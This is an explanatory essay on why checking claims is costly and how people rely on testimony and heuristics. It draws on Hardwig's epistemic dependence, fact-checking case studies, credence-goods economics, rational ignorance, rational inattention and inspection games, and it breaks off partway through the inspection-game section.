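# Why checking claims is so costly, and the heuristics people use when they cannot check

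## Why do people believe so much that they have never checked?

Most of what people believe comes from others. They learn their date of birth from their parents, the distance to the sun from a textbook and the state of their arteries from a doctor, and they seldom gather their own evidence. Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for believing something because others have the evidence for it, without having that evidence oneself. People depend on others in this way mostly because checking takes time, money, access and training, and nobody has enough of these to check more than a small fraction of what they believe. They therefore rely on signs of credibility that are easier to check, and these signs sometimes mislead them. Philosophers have asked whether such beliefs can be rational, economists when information is worth acquiring, and psychologists how people decide whom to believe.

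Even everyday medical advice can take a lot of work to check. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) advises in *Paracetamol for adults* that adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen if they need to, and in *Cautions with other medicines* it calls the combination safe. To establish this unaided, a person would have to find out, among other things, whether either drug changes how the body absorbs or clears the other. Tanner, Aspley and colleagues (2010), in *The pharmacokinetic profile of a novel fixed-dose combination tablet*, did this for a tablet that contains both. They screened 45 people, of whom 25 finished the main study. Each volunteer took four treatments on separate occasions (each drug alone, the combination on an empty stomach, and the combination after a meal) and gave 14 blood samples per treatment, or about 1,400 samples in total. The study needed an ethics committee's approval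 and a laboratory to measure the drugs by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separates the molecules in a sample and identifies them by mass. On an empty stomach, drug levels were much the same for the combination as for either drug alone, except that paracetamol peaked about ten minutes sooner.

All this covers a small part of the claim. The volunteers were healthy and 31 years old on average, and the researchers turned away anyone with a history of peptic ulcers, because ibuprofen is particularly risky for such people. Twenty-five people are also far too few to reveal a rare harm. If a harm affects each patient with probability r, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3. So after n patients without a single case, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*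 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges doctors and surgeons to keep this rule in mind. By the same rule, researchers must study 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 (*Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, BMJ, 2017). Even if a harm affected one person in ten, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no cases among 25 volunteers.

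Medical records allow larger studies. *Concomitant use of ibuprofen and paracetamol* (De Vries and colleagues, 2010) compared outcomes such as heart attack, stroke, kidney failure and death among 1.2 million British patients whose doctors had prescribed one drug, the other or both. The combination did not appear to change the known risks. Peterson and Naunton objected, in *Safety of ibuprofen vs. paracetamol* (2011), that the principal manufacturer of ibuprofen had funded the study, and that the patient groups were not comparable, since doctors would tend to avoid ibuprofen for people with heart disease, ulcers or kidney disease. CPRD, a British service that supplies patient records for research, explains in *Paracetamol versus ibuprofen* how such prescribing can mislead researchers. A person with a stomach ulcer gets paracetamol because ibuprofen might make the ulcer bleed, and the records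 then seem to link paracetamol with ulcers.

Even a finished check would need to be revisited as new studies appeared. *Incidence of Side Effects Associated With Acetaminophen*, which uses the American name for paracetamol, compares about 180,000 users aged 65 and over with 402,000 non-users and links the drug to peptic ulcers, heart failure and chronic kidney failure. The bias that CPRD describes may account for part of that link, but working out how much would take another project.

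A person with a headache does none of this. They read the packet or ask a pharmacist.

The blood samples and patient records were used to attempt *verification*, or checking, which means gathering evidence on whether a claim is true, beyond the claim itself and the impression it makes. The NHS's advice is *testimony*, which is what others tell us, in speech or writing, taken as a ground for belief. Its reader is typically a *layperson*, someone without expertise in the claim's field. A layperson in one field may be an expert in another; a chemist who runs a mass spectrometer may not know how to correct patient records for bias. A reader who accepts the advice because a national health service gave it is using a *heuristic*, a low-effort rule for accepting or rejecting a claim without checking it. Heuristics rely on *cues*, easily observed features of a claim or its source, such as the NHS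 logo or the last review date at the foot of the page, 24 March 2026. A reader can take in that date in a second without learning what the reviewers did.

People can also check the source of a claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver could check the claims by watching the traffic. Instead, he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, which is a check on the source. Peterson and Naunton checked the painkiller study both ways, by asking who had paid for it and by comparing the patients in its three groups. Checking the source usually takes less work but is less conclusive, because a blindfolded man may guess right and a study that a manufacturer paid for may be sound.

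### Hardwig's argument for relying on others

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the American philosopher John Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even if the believer has never checked the claim and could not do so. He starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". His argument concerns an expert A, a layperson B and a proposition p for which evidence exists.

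1. A has good reasons to believe p, in the form of evidence. B does not.
2. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
3. B may be unable to gather A's evidence, to assess it, or even to understand it.
4. B's belief in p is rational all the same.

In the second step, B's good reasons are reasons to think that A carried out whatever inquiry p calls for. When a garage attendant says the oil level is fine, B only has to suppose that he looked, but with an expert, B has to suppose an inquiry that was "sustained, prolonged, and systematic". Hardwig holds only that when a question needs long inquiry, and long inquiry helps to answer it, people who have done that inquiry are less likely to be mistaken than people who have not.

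The third step is that people may not be able to check a claim even if they have the time. Hardwig says he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, and he doubts that any amount of effort would enable him to grasp the evidence for relativity. He can follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he lacks the training in research methods to judge its quality. He also cites Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagine a layperson in an observatory or a chemical laboratory. If this person managed to take a measurement and it contradicted established science, the sensible conclusion would be that they had made a mistake. The same applies to someone who tries the two painkillers at home and feels queasy afterwards. An untrained person's check can be so unreliable that the result should not change anyone's mind, including their own.

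Hardwig defends the fourth step by arguing that denying it leads to an absurd conclusion. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If B's belief were irrational, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. A critic could accept this conclusion and call most belief irrational, but would then need another word to distinguish a person who takes a cardiologist's advice about the heart from one who takes an astrologer's. People use the word "rational" mainly to make that distinction.

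Hardwig also attacks the ideal of thinking for oneself, which he traces to Kant and Descartes. With enough talent, he could stop relying on any given expert. But if he tried to stop relying on all of them, he writes, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the ones he gave up. A patient who asks other physicians which cardiologist is best is still not independent, because he now relies on their judgement as well as the cardiologist's. Hardwig concludes that a patient should not read up on an illness and then make his own diagnosis. This is a much stronger claim than that deferring can be rational, and whether it is better to weigh arguments oneself or to defer is still disputed. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, for instance, Dellsén defends the ideal for experts themselves.

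Experts need other experts too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on the production of certain short-lived particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig what the work had involved. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 collecting data. They went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Bugg expected a better technique to overtake their measurement within three years, long before a lone physicist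 could have repeated the experiment.

### Does an expert's word count as evidence?

Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, but are not evidence for p at all. Other philosophers have found this claim much harder to accept. Hardwig takes evidence to be "anything that counts toward establishing the truth of p", and argues that the case for p gets no stronger when B hears about A's evidence. Besides, a chain of people who each cite the next must end with somebody who has the evidence, because citing alone cannot establish a truth.

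Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to trust A on p is itself evidence for p, for B. Hardwig had anticipated this objection and answered it in a footnote. He argues that if another expert, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence can rebut C, not B's grounds for trusting A. He also thinks that B could have good reason to trust A even when no evidence for p exists. This second reply seems weak, because misleading evidence is still evidence. A planted fingerprint, for example, counts against an innocent suspect until somebody discovers that it was planted. Hardwig falls back on the claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's, whatever we call them, and says that most of his argument needs only this.

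Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, puts the objection in terms of probability. Let E be the statement that an expert has asserted p, and K the statement that the expert has evidence good enough to support belief in p. One statement is evidence for another if learning the first should raise a person's confidence in the second. Moretti then relies on a theorem with three conditions:

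- E raises the probability of K.
- K raises the probability of p.
- Once it is settled whether K is true, learning E does not lower the probability of p.

If all three hold, E raises the probability of p. In an invented example, a layperson thinks it 30% likely that the expert has good evidence, and 90% likely after hearing the expert assert p. If p is 95% likely when the expert has such evidence and 50% likely otherwise, and the assertion affects the probability of p in no other way, the layperson's confidence in p rises from 63.5% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5) to 90.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5). Moretti limits the argument to mathematics and the natural sciences, because an economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one. Within those fields, the conditions look easy to meet in ordinary cases.

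Moretti, building on Almassi, also finds a problem within Hardwig's position. If testimony is never evidence, an expert who learned something from a colleague has no evidence for it, and Hardwig himself says that experts learn a great deal this way. A pharmacist who says that the two painkillers can be taken together has probably never run a trial, so a customer who supposes that the pharmacist has evidence would usually be wrong. Yet this supposition was meant to make the customer's trust rational.

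Moretti notes that Hardwig could reply that he means evidence for the community as a whole. When one more person hears what epidemiologists have found about smoking, humanity's stock of evidence on smoking does not grow. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, draws a similar line with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. "Many experts say so" is a poor answer if someone asks what *the* evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer, but a fair answer if they ask what *my* evidence is. Read this way, Hardwig's thesis is true, but as Moretti says, it loses most of its interest, and the problem about the pharmacist remains. For an individual deciding what to believe, the critics have the stronger case, because finding out about a source is a way, though often a weak one, of finding out whether the claim is true.

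How firmly to believe an expert also depends on whether testimony is evidence. Ward distinguishes strong deference, in which a person adopts the expert's belief with the same confidence as the expert, from weak deference, in which the person treats the expert's word as one piece of evidence and weighs it by how good their reasons are for trusting that expert. Hardwig speaks of "passively and uncritically accepting" what experts say, and Ward reads him as defending strong deference. If testimony is evidence, weak deference makes more sense, because an expert may be more likely to be right than a layperson who guesses and still not be likely enough to be right for others to believe them.

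### When the expert is wrong or dishonest

Ward's example is an English murder case, *R v Dallagher*. A witness who presented himself as an expert in ear-prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that Dallagher's ear had left marks on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and prosecutors dropped the charges after tests showed that DNA in the marks was not Dallagher's. The jurors could not have assessed ear-print analysis themselves, and because the technique was then so primitive, they also had no good basis for sharing the witness's certainty.

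Asking other experts might not have helped. Ward points out that in parts of forensic science and psychology, experts certify one another and appear to agree, although nobody has rigorously tested the assumptions they share. Hardwig thinks deference is inescapable partly because experts must vouch for one another, but Ward sees this as a reason to defer less.

Hardwig concedes that even a careful layperson will sometimes trust someone whose claim to expertise is fake or mistaken, and that the best experts of the day may be wrong. He also lets a layperson refuse to defer on personal grounds, for instance because the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such grounds matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a colleague's arguments whatever the colleague's motives. But these grounds are hard to apply. Anyone can understand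 that a manufacturer paid for the painkiller study, but judging how far that should lower confidence in the result requires knowing how such studies go wrong. A layperson who asks two people with that knowledge may get two answers, and must then choose between rival experts.

Dishonesty is harder still to spot, even in a close colleague. Hardwig describes the horror scientists feel when a fraud comes to light and they realise how much of their own work rests on results they never verified. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds senior scientists responsible when they have blindly trusted a co-author who proves to be dishonest, and urges researchers to judge their peers' character as best they can. Those scientists have at least worked with the person they are judging, whereas a layperson often knows little more than the person's name, title and employer.

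## What makes a claim expensive to check?

A layperson who wants more to go on than a source's name and title has to do some checking, and the difficulty varies enormously from claim to claim. A claim's *verification cost* is the time, money, access, training and effort needed to check it to a given reliability. The checker has to find the evidence, get hold of it, know enough to judge it, and decide how far to follow the further claims it rests on. Checking a single number in a news story can involve all of these steps.

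### One statistic, traced to its source

Borel (2018), in *Can artificial intelligence beat fake news?*, describes checking the first 300 words of a 2015 article on Infowars, an American website known for false stories. According to the article's opening sentence, updated NASA satellite data showed that the polar ice caps had not retreated significantly since measurements began in 1979.

The sentence linked to a University of Illinois website that no longer worked. Borel, a journalist who has written a guide to fact-checking, emailed the university, and a department head put her in touch with John Walsh, a researcher who had worked on the site. He told her that the National Snow and Ice Data Center in Colorado had cleaned up NASA's raw readings for Arctic sea ice before the university analysed and published them. Walsh could not reconcile the Infowars claim with what the site used to show.

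Borel next searched the scientific literature, found a paper on global sea-ice trends in the *Journal of Climate*, and interviewed its author, Claire Parkinson of NASA. Parkinson told her that the satellite record did begin around 1979, but that it showed a general retreat. Arctic ice had shrunk faster than Antarctic ice had grown, and the article had mixed up the figures for the two.

Borel spent six hours checking the whole 16-sentence passage and found all but two sentences wrong or misleading. She gives no times for the separate steps, so the table's first four rows are a rough guess at how long the opening sentence took her. The last two rows estimate how long further checking would have taken.

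| Step | Working time |
|---|---|
| Follow the dead link and find someone who worked on the site | 15 minutes, plus the wait for replies |
| Interview him about where the data came from | 30 minutes |
| Find and read the main study | 1 hour |
| Interview its author about her methods and results | 30 minutes |
| Recalculate the trend from the data centre's figures | 1–2 days, for someone with the training |
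| Review the rest of the literature systematically | About 1,100 hours, if it takes as long as a medical review |

Borel stopped after the fourth step, when a published paper and two scientists had satisfied her. She was therefore still relying on testimony, although from people much better placed to know than the article's writer.

### Where the cost comes from

Just finding the evidence can take days. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question and weigh them together. Medical librarians surveyed for *It takes longer than you think* reported spending an average of 26.9 hours per review, mostly on designing the search and adapting it to different databases. Most of the studies such searches find are irrelevant. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) examined 195 published medical reviews.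 The searches returned between 27 and 92,020 studies, and the reviewers kept about 3% of them on average.

A checker who finds the evidence may still be unable to access it. The full text of *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973), an economics paper about services that buyers cannot judge, is available online only by subscription. Other evidence is unavailable even to people willing to pay, because many governments choose not to publish reliable statistics. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) describes some statistical claims about those countries as virtually impossible to verify. Borel also had an advantage in getting access, because a scientist is more likely to take a call from a journalist than from a curious reader.

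Judging the evidence takes training, even when the claim is one short sentence. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) includes the claim that higher courts overturn close to 80% of the decisions of the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court. A search turns up a typical rate of around 70% for all such courts, which makes the Ninth Circuit look only slightly unusual. It also turns up a rate for the Ninth Circuit of 2.5 reversals per thousand decisions, by far the highest in the country. The percentages cover only cases the Supreme Court agreed to hear, while the rate per thousand covers all the Ninth Circuit's decisions. A reader who does not know that the Supreme Court hears very few cases could easily think one of these numbers refutes another.

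Each piece of evidence also rests on further claims. Fan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to break 6,897 professionally checked claims into questions, and they produced about three per claim. For example, to check whether Social Security "was basically invented" at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, a checker has to ask what social security is, who came up with it and when Roosevelt introduced it. The answers come from other pages, which may also be wrong. Another sentence in the Infowars article said Al Gore had warned that Arctic ice might disappear by 2014. It linked to a *Daily Mail* article that quoted Gore's 2007 Nobel lecture, and Borel had to read the lecture itself to find that the newspaper had cut his caveats. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

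Checking also takes longer the surer the checker wants to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses Koopman's 1957 search theory to model checking as a search for a hidden object. In this model, the checker catches the same share of the remaining errors in each further minute. If a checker catches half of them every ten minutes, cutting the chance of an error from 10% to 1% takes about 33 minutes, and cutting it to 0.1% takes another 33. Certifying that a source is reliable takes far more work. By the same rule as for rare side effects, showing that its error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a single error. The search model is also optimistic, since it assumes that a patient checker would eventually find any error, while someone who rereads a paper with invented data may never find the problem.

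### How long checking takes

Professional fact-checkers spend between 15 minutes and a day on a single claim, according to a 2015 estimate cited by Fan and colleagues. Some of that time may go to work other than checking, since the professionals interviewed for NYU's *True or false* described a process that runs from choosing a claim to writing up and distributing a report.

Ordinary readers can be quicker. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a set of tools, some AI-based, to check articles that relied on data. They each spent 24.3 minutes on average and reached six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. They judged 11% of the claims they ruled on to be unverifiable. Quick verdicts may be wrong, though. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers with a search engine were right only about 58% of the time.

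Questions that need a systematic review take thousands of times more work. Allen and Olkin, whose work Borah and colleagues cite, used time logs from 37 reviews by specialists at a private company. The median was 1,110 hours, or about 28 forty-hour weeks, and the range was 216 to 2,518 hours. In Borah and colleagues' own sample, a review had five authors on average and took 67 weeks from registration to publication. That figure includes time spent waiting for journals and doing other work, so it is a better measure of how long the public waits for an answer than of how much labour the answer takes. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that reviewers underestimated the time they would need, expecting 6.8 months and taking 11.5, not counting the wait for publication.

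AI has begun to sharply reduce the work of checking claims. An AI workflow called otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, in two days. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* estimates that the same work would take about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The workflow also found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and the update changed whether a result was statistically significant in three of the reviews. Software like this makes finding and sifting published studies much faster, but it cannot recover data that nobody collected or released, and a reader who relies on its output has a new source to assess.

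### Is it cheaper to make a claim than to refute it?

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had similarly complained in 1845 that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed a long, dry argument to show what it left out.

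A false claim is usually harder to refute than to make, as Brandolini's adage says, because someone who does not care whether it is true can skip the inquiry that refuting it requires. For example, nine months after Iceland's football team knocked England out of the 2016 European Championship, an Icelandic doctor joked on Twitter that the victory had caused a baby boom. News outlets around the world repeated this as fact, and it took a statistical analysis of births to show that it was false.

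Nobody appears to have measured the ratio systematically, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Jeff Yates, a Canadian journalist, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that he thought had taken 15 minutes to make, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1 at eight hours a day. Borel's six hours would fit Brandolini's 10 to 1 if the Infowars author had spent 36 minutes on the same 300 words, but there is no record of how long he took. People also tend to talk about the checks that exhausted them, which probably makes the typical ratio look higher than it is. It is also unclear when a refutation is complete, because one that satisfies a scientist may not satisfy someone who liked the original claim.

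The adage also compares careless claims with careful refutations. When people make a claim carefully, refuting it can take about as much effort as making it, or far less. The particle physicists in Hardwig's example spent more than 100 person-years on their measurement. A rival team that repeated the whole experiment might have spent about as much, while a colleague who spotted a mistake in the calculations would have spent far less. Some false claims are also easy to refute. If someone says a shop is shut, a phone call may settle it.

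A refutation can also serve everyone who encounters the claim, so the effort of checking each claim might be manageable if enough people did it, but few do it for a living. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. With so few checkers, a persuader can make so many claims that most go unanswered.

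### Why checking a sudoku is different

Mathematicians and programmers often expect checking an answer to be easier than finding it. Cook (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer given the primes can confirm the answer in a split second. Wei gives crosswords, sudoku and websites as other examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A team of engineers may need years to build something like Instagram, but a user can quickly tell whether it works.

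A finished sudoku is easy to check because the grid contains all the evidence. It is correct if it matches the printed clues and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, even if the solver guessed or copied the answer. Every step of a mathematical proof must follow from what came before, so a reader with the right training (or a computer, if the proof is in a suitable formal language) can also check it without trusting the mathematician. But a table of ice measurements may look the same whether a satellite took the readings or somebody invented them, so a checker also has to examine the instruments, the processing and the people involved.

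Even in mathematics, a claim is easy to check only if the right evidence comes with it. Suppose someone presents a 2,000-digit number and says it is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes takes moments, but someone who has only the product may have no practical way to confirm the claim. With the primes as well, they can check it in a split second. Much expert advice also comes without the evidence needed to check it. A doctor who recommends a drug rarely provides the trials behind it, and most patients could not assess them anyway.

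Claims that something is free of faults are particularly hard to check. A user can see that a website loads, but to establish that it is secure, someone has to rule out every possible attack. Similarly, establishing that two painkillers are safe together means ruling out every kind of harm in every kind of patient. Those who think that checking is usually easier reply that once somebody points to a particular fault, others can often confirm it quickly. This is a good reason to pay people to look for faults. But quick confirmation helps much less when nobody reports a fault, because there may be none or the searchers may not have looked in the right place.

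### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after using them

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, whose quality buyers can judge by inspection before paying, from *experience goods*, whose quality they discover through use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of search goods and wine as an example of experience goods. Darby and Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers cannot cheaply judge even after use. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples.

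Claims also differ in how well experience can test them. A person can test a forecast of rain by waiting a day, much as they test a wine by drinking it. But a patient who takes a drug to prevent heart attacks, and then doesn't have one, can't tell whether the drug worked, because many such patients would have been fine without it. For claims like this, one person's experience is almost no evidence, and learning more would take a trial with many people.

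*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a mechanic repairing a car may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment) or charge for work he did not do (overcharging). The customer can see whether the car runs, which exposes some undertreatment. But a car runs just as well after an unnecessary engine replacement as after the small adjustment it needed. Customers are often advised to ask for the old part back. This makes it harder to charge for a part that was never replaced, but only a customer who can tell a worn part from a sound one will learn whether it needed replacing.

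Field experiments suggest that experts often take advantage of this. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes one in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them recommended some. It also cites a study of undercover visits to garages, where more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Service was not significantly better for customers who seemed likely to return than for one-off customers. Neither experiment cleanly separates dishonesty from error, since a dentist who misreads an X-ray recommends the same filling as one who wants the money, and the patient pays for it in both cases.

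Economists disagree about whether competition can keep experts honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that it can if customers are alike, if they have the work done wherever they get the diagnosis, and if they can either verify which repair they received or hold the expert liable for one that fails. Where customers can verify the repair, for example, prices settle so that a mechanic makes the same profit on every type of repair and so gains nothing by recommending an expensive one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who differ in how hard they find it to shop around and who cannot judge what they need before or after the repair, and in this model some fraud always persists. Their assumptions seem closer to real garages and surgeries, where customers differ and some can easily go elsewhere. Even so, 130 of the 180 Swiss dentists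 recommended no treatment, so a market with some fraud can still give most customers honest advice.

### Who pays the most?

Checking a claim takes the most work for people who will never need to check another in the same field. A cardiologist trains once and uses that training on thousands of claims, whereas a patient would need the same training for a single decision. People who already have the knowledge, or live with someone who does, seem to do better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may be healthier or less willing to have surgery, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

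People with less money or status can afford fewer checks, and experts may also treat them worse. In the Swiss dental experiment, dentists recommended needless treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to have low socio-economic status. They may have expected such a patient to be less likely to question them or seek a second opinion. Visitors who do not know a city are also at a disadvantage, because they cannot tell whether a taxi is taking the shortest route. In one experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour.

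Money buys subscriptions, second opinions and other people's time, but it does not entirely solve the problem of checking claims. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines that somebody knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could afford it, but he could not tell that person apart from the thousands who wrongly claim to know. If he hired advisers, he would have to work out which of them to believe. He could pay for clinical trials, which would eventually show whether a treatment worked, but somebody would still have to decide which of the thousands of proposals to test first.

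## When is checking worth what it costs?

Nobody can check everything, so people have to choose what to check. Suppose a woman is about to buy a used bicycle that the seller says is in good order, and a mechanic will inspect it for £20. If the seller is wrong and she buys it, she loses £200. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is wrong, trusting him costs her £60 on average, so the inspection is worth paying for. If she thinks the chance is only 5%, trusting him costs her £10 on average, which is less than the £20 she would pay for the inspection.

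Let p be the probability that a claim is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, d the chance that a check catches the error, and C the verification cost. Checking then pays only if

p × L × d > C

If the mechanic never misses a fault, d is 1 and the inspection pays only if p is above 10%; if he misses half the faults, p has to be above 20%. A mechanic may also reject a sound bicycle. Suppose the one who misses half the faults also rejects one sound bicycle in ten, and a sound bicycle would leave the woman £100 better off. At p = 25%, his inspection prevents an average of £25 in losses but costs her an average of £7.50 in missed bargains, which leaves £17.50, less than his fee.

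The rule assumes that the person would accept the claim without a check. Someone who would reject it gains from checking if the claim turns out to be true. If the woman would otherwise walk away, a perfect inspection is worth (1 − p) × £100 to her, which is more than £20 as long as p is below 80%. So the inspection pays if p is between 10% and 80%. It is worth most, about £67, when p is one in three, because she would then be equally happy to buy or to walk away. If no result could change her decision, the inspection is worth nothing to her.

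The value of checking a claim depends partly on how many people will act on it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the NHS is wrong to say paracetamol can be taken with ibuprofen, and that acting on the mistake would do a patient £50,000 worth of harm. Even a perfect check would then be worth only £5 to that patient, which is why someone with a headache reads the packet instead of running a trial. For an agency that advises a million such patients, the same check would be worth £5 million, which might well be more than a trial costs.

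### Rational ignorance

The American economist Anthony Downs applied this reasoning to voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He introduced the term *rational ignorance* for staying uninformed because learning would take more time and effort than its expected benefit justifies. A voter who studies the candidates does all that work herself, but her vote will almost certainly not decide the election.

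Suppose the worse of two governments would leave a voter £10,000 poorer than the better one. She is about to vote based on a claim that has a 50% chance of being false, and checking it would show her which government is better for her. If she alone chose the government, the check would be worth £5,000 to her. If her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, the check is worth a twentieth of a penny. But if millions of voters reason this way and vote based on the same false claim, each of them may end up £10,000 poorer.

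The check is worth more to a voter who cares about other people. If the worse government would cost each of 50 million people £100, the total loss is £5 billion, and the check is worth £250 to someone who values a stranger's pound as much as her own. If she values it at a hundredth of her own, the check is worth £2.50, or perhaps ten minutes of her time. Some economists use a similar argument to explain why people vote at all. But the voter also has to work out which government would be better for everyone else, which may take more checking than working out which would be better for her. Downs's argument therefore explains why many voters know little about politics, but it does not show that every voter would be wasting her time by learning more.

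### Attention as a limited quantity

So far a check has been something a person either makes or doesn't, but people can also check partially, by skimming an article, asking one question or reading the first page of results. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled this by assuming that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so much data per second. This grew into the theory of *rational inattention*, in which people choose what to attend to and how closely. Sims set a fixed limit on the amount of information (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*), but many later models instead subtract an amount, written λ (lambda), from a person's payoff for each unit of information.

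The unit comes from information theory, in which *entropy* measures uncertainty. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ Pₖ log Pₖ. It is zero for someone who is certain, and for a yes-or-no question it is highest when the odds are even. The information a person acquires is the average fall in entropy, and the cost is λ times that amount.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how someone who faces this cost should choose among a set of options. The probability of choosing option i, when the options' true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, is

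P(i | v) = P⁰(i) × exp(vᵢ/λ) ÷ Σⱼ [P⁰(j) × exp(vⱼ/λ)]

Here P⁰(i) is how often the person would choose option i on average, over all the situations she thinks possible. It is high for options that looked good before she learned anything. Each option's weight combines how good it looked beforehand with how good it really is, and the chance that she chooses it is its share of the total weight. When λ is small, her choice depends mostly on the true payoffs. As λ grows, exp(v/λ) becomes nearly the same for every option, so her choice depends mostly on her prior beliefs.

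For example, suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and someone gains £100 by judging it correctly and nothing by judging it wrongly. The formula gives these results, with information measured in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits):

| Price per unit of information | Chance of accepting the claim if it is true | Chance of accepting it if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| £25 | 99% | 4% |
| £50 | 96% | 30% |
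| £100 | 97% | 84% |
| £120 or more | 100% | 100% |

At £50 a unit, a complete check would cost £30.50 and leave £69.50 of the £100, slightly less than the £70 that accepting the claim unchecked is worth on average. The best choice is a partial check that costs about £12 and makes the person right 88% of the time, which leaves about £76. At £120 a unit, she does not check at all, and she accepts a false claim as readily as a true one because claims of that kind are usually true.

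Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the price, because only the ratio v/λ matters. Someone with £200 at stake and a price of £50 behaves like someone with £100 at stake and a price of £25. Maćkowiak and colleagues therefore expect people to give little attention to political facts when their personal stakes are low, as Downs argued. Rational inattention also predicts that as the price of information rises, people increasingly err towards what they already believed, so a persuader whose false claims fit the audience's expectations is less likely to be found out.

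The standard formula also assigns the same cost to every unit of information, whatever it is about, although one claim can be much harder to check than another that is equally uncertain. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that modellers can use other cost functions, but the exact formula then no longer holds.

### When the speaker expects a check

The bicycle seller may choose what to say based on how likely the buyer is to check. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling. Rain does not depend on who has an umbrella, but the police can respond to how drivers behave. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather.

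Economists and political scientists study such situations as *inspection games*. Suppose the seller knows his bicycle is faulty. If he lies, he gains g when the buyer does not check and pays a penalty f when she does. If he tells the truth, he gains nothing. The buyer can pay C for a perfect check, or trust him and lose L if he is lying.

Neither of them can settle on always doing the same thing. If the buyer never checked, the seller would always lie, so she would start checking every time. He would then stop lying, and she would have no reason to go on paying for checks. The game has a single equilibrium, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out in a general form, and in it both sides act unpredictably. Each acts at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

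- The buyer is indifferent between checking and trusting when the lying rate times L equals C, so the seller lies at a rate of C/L.
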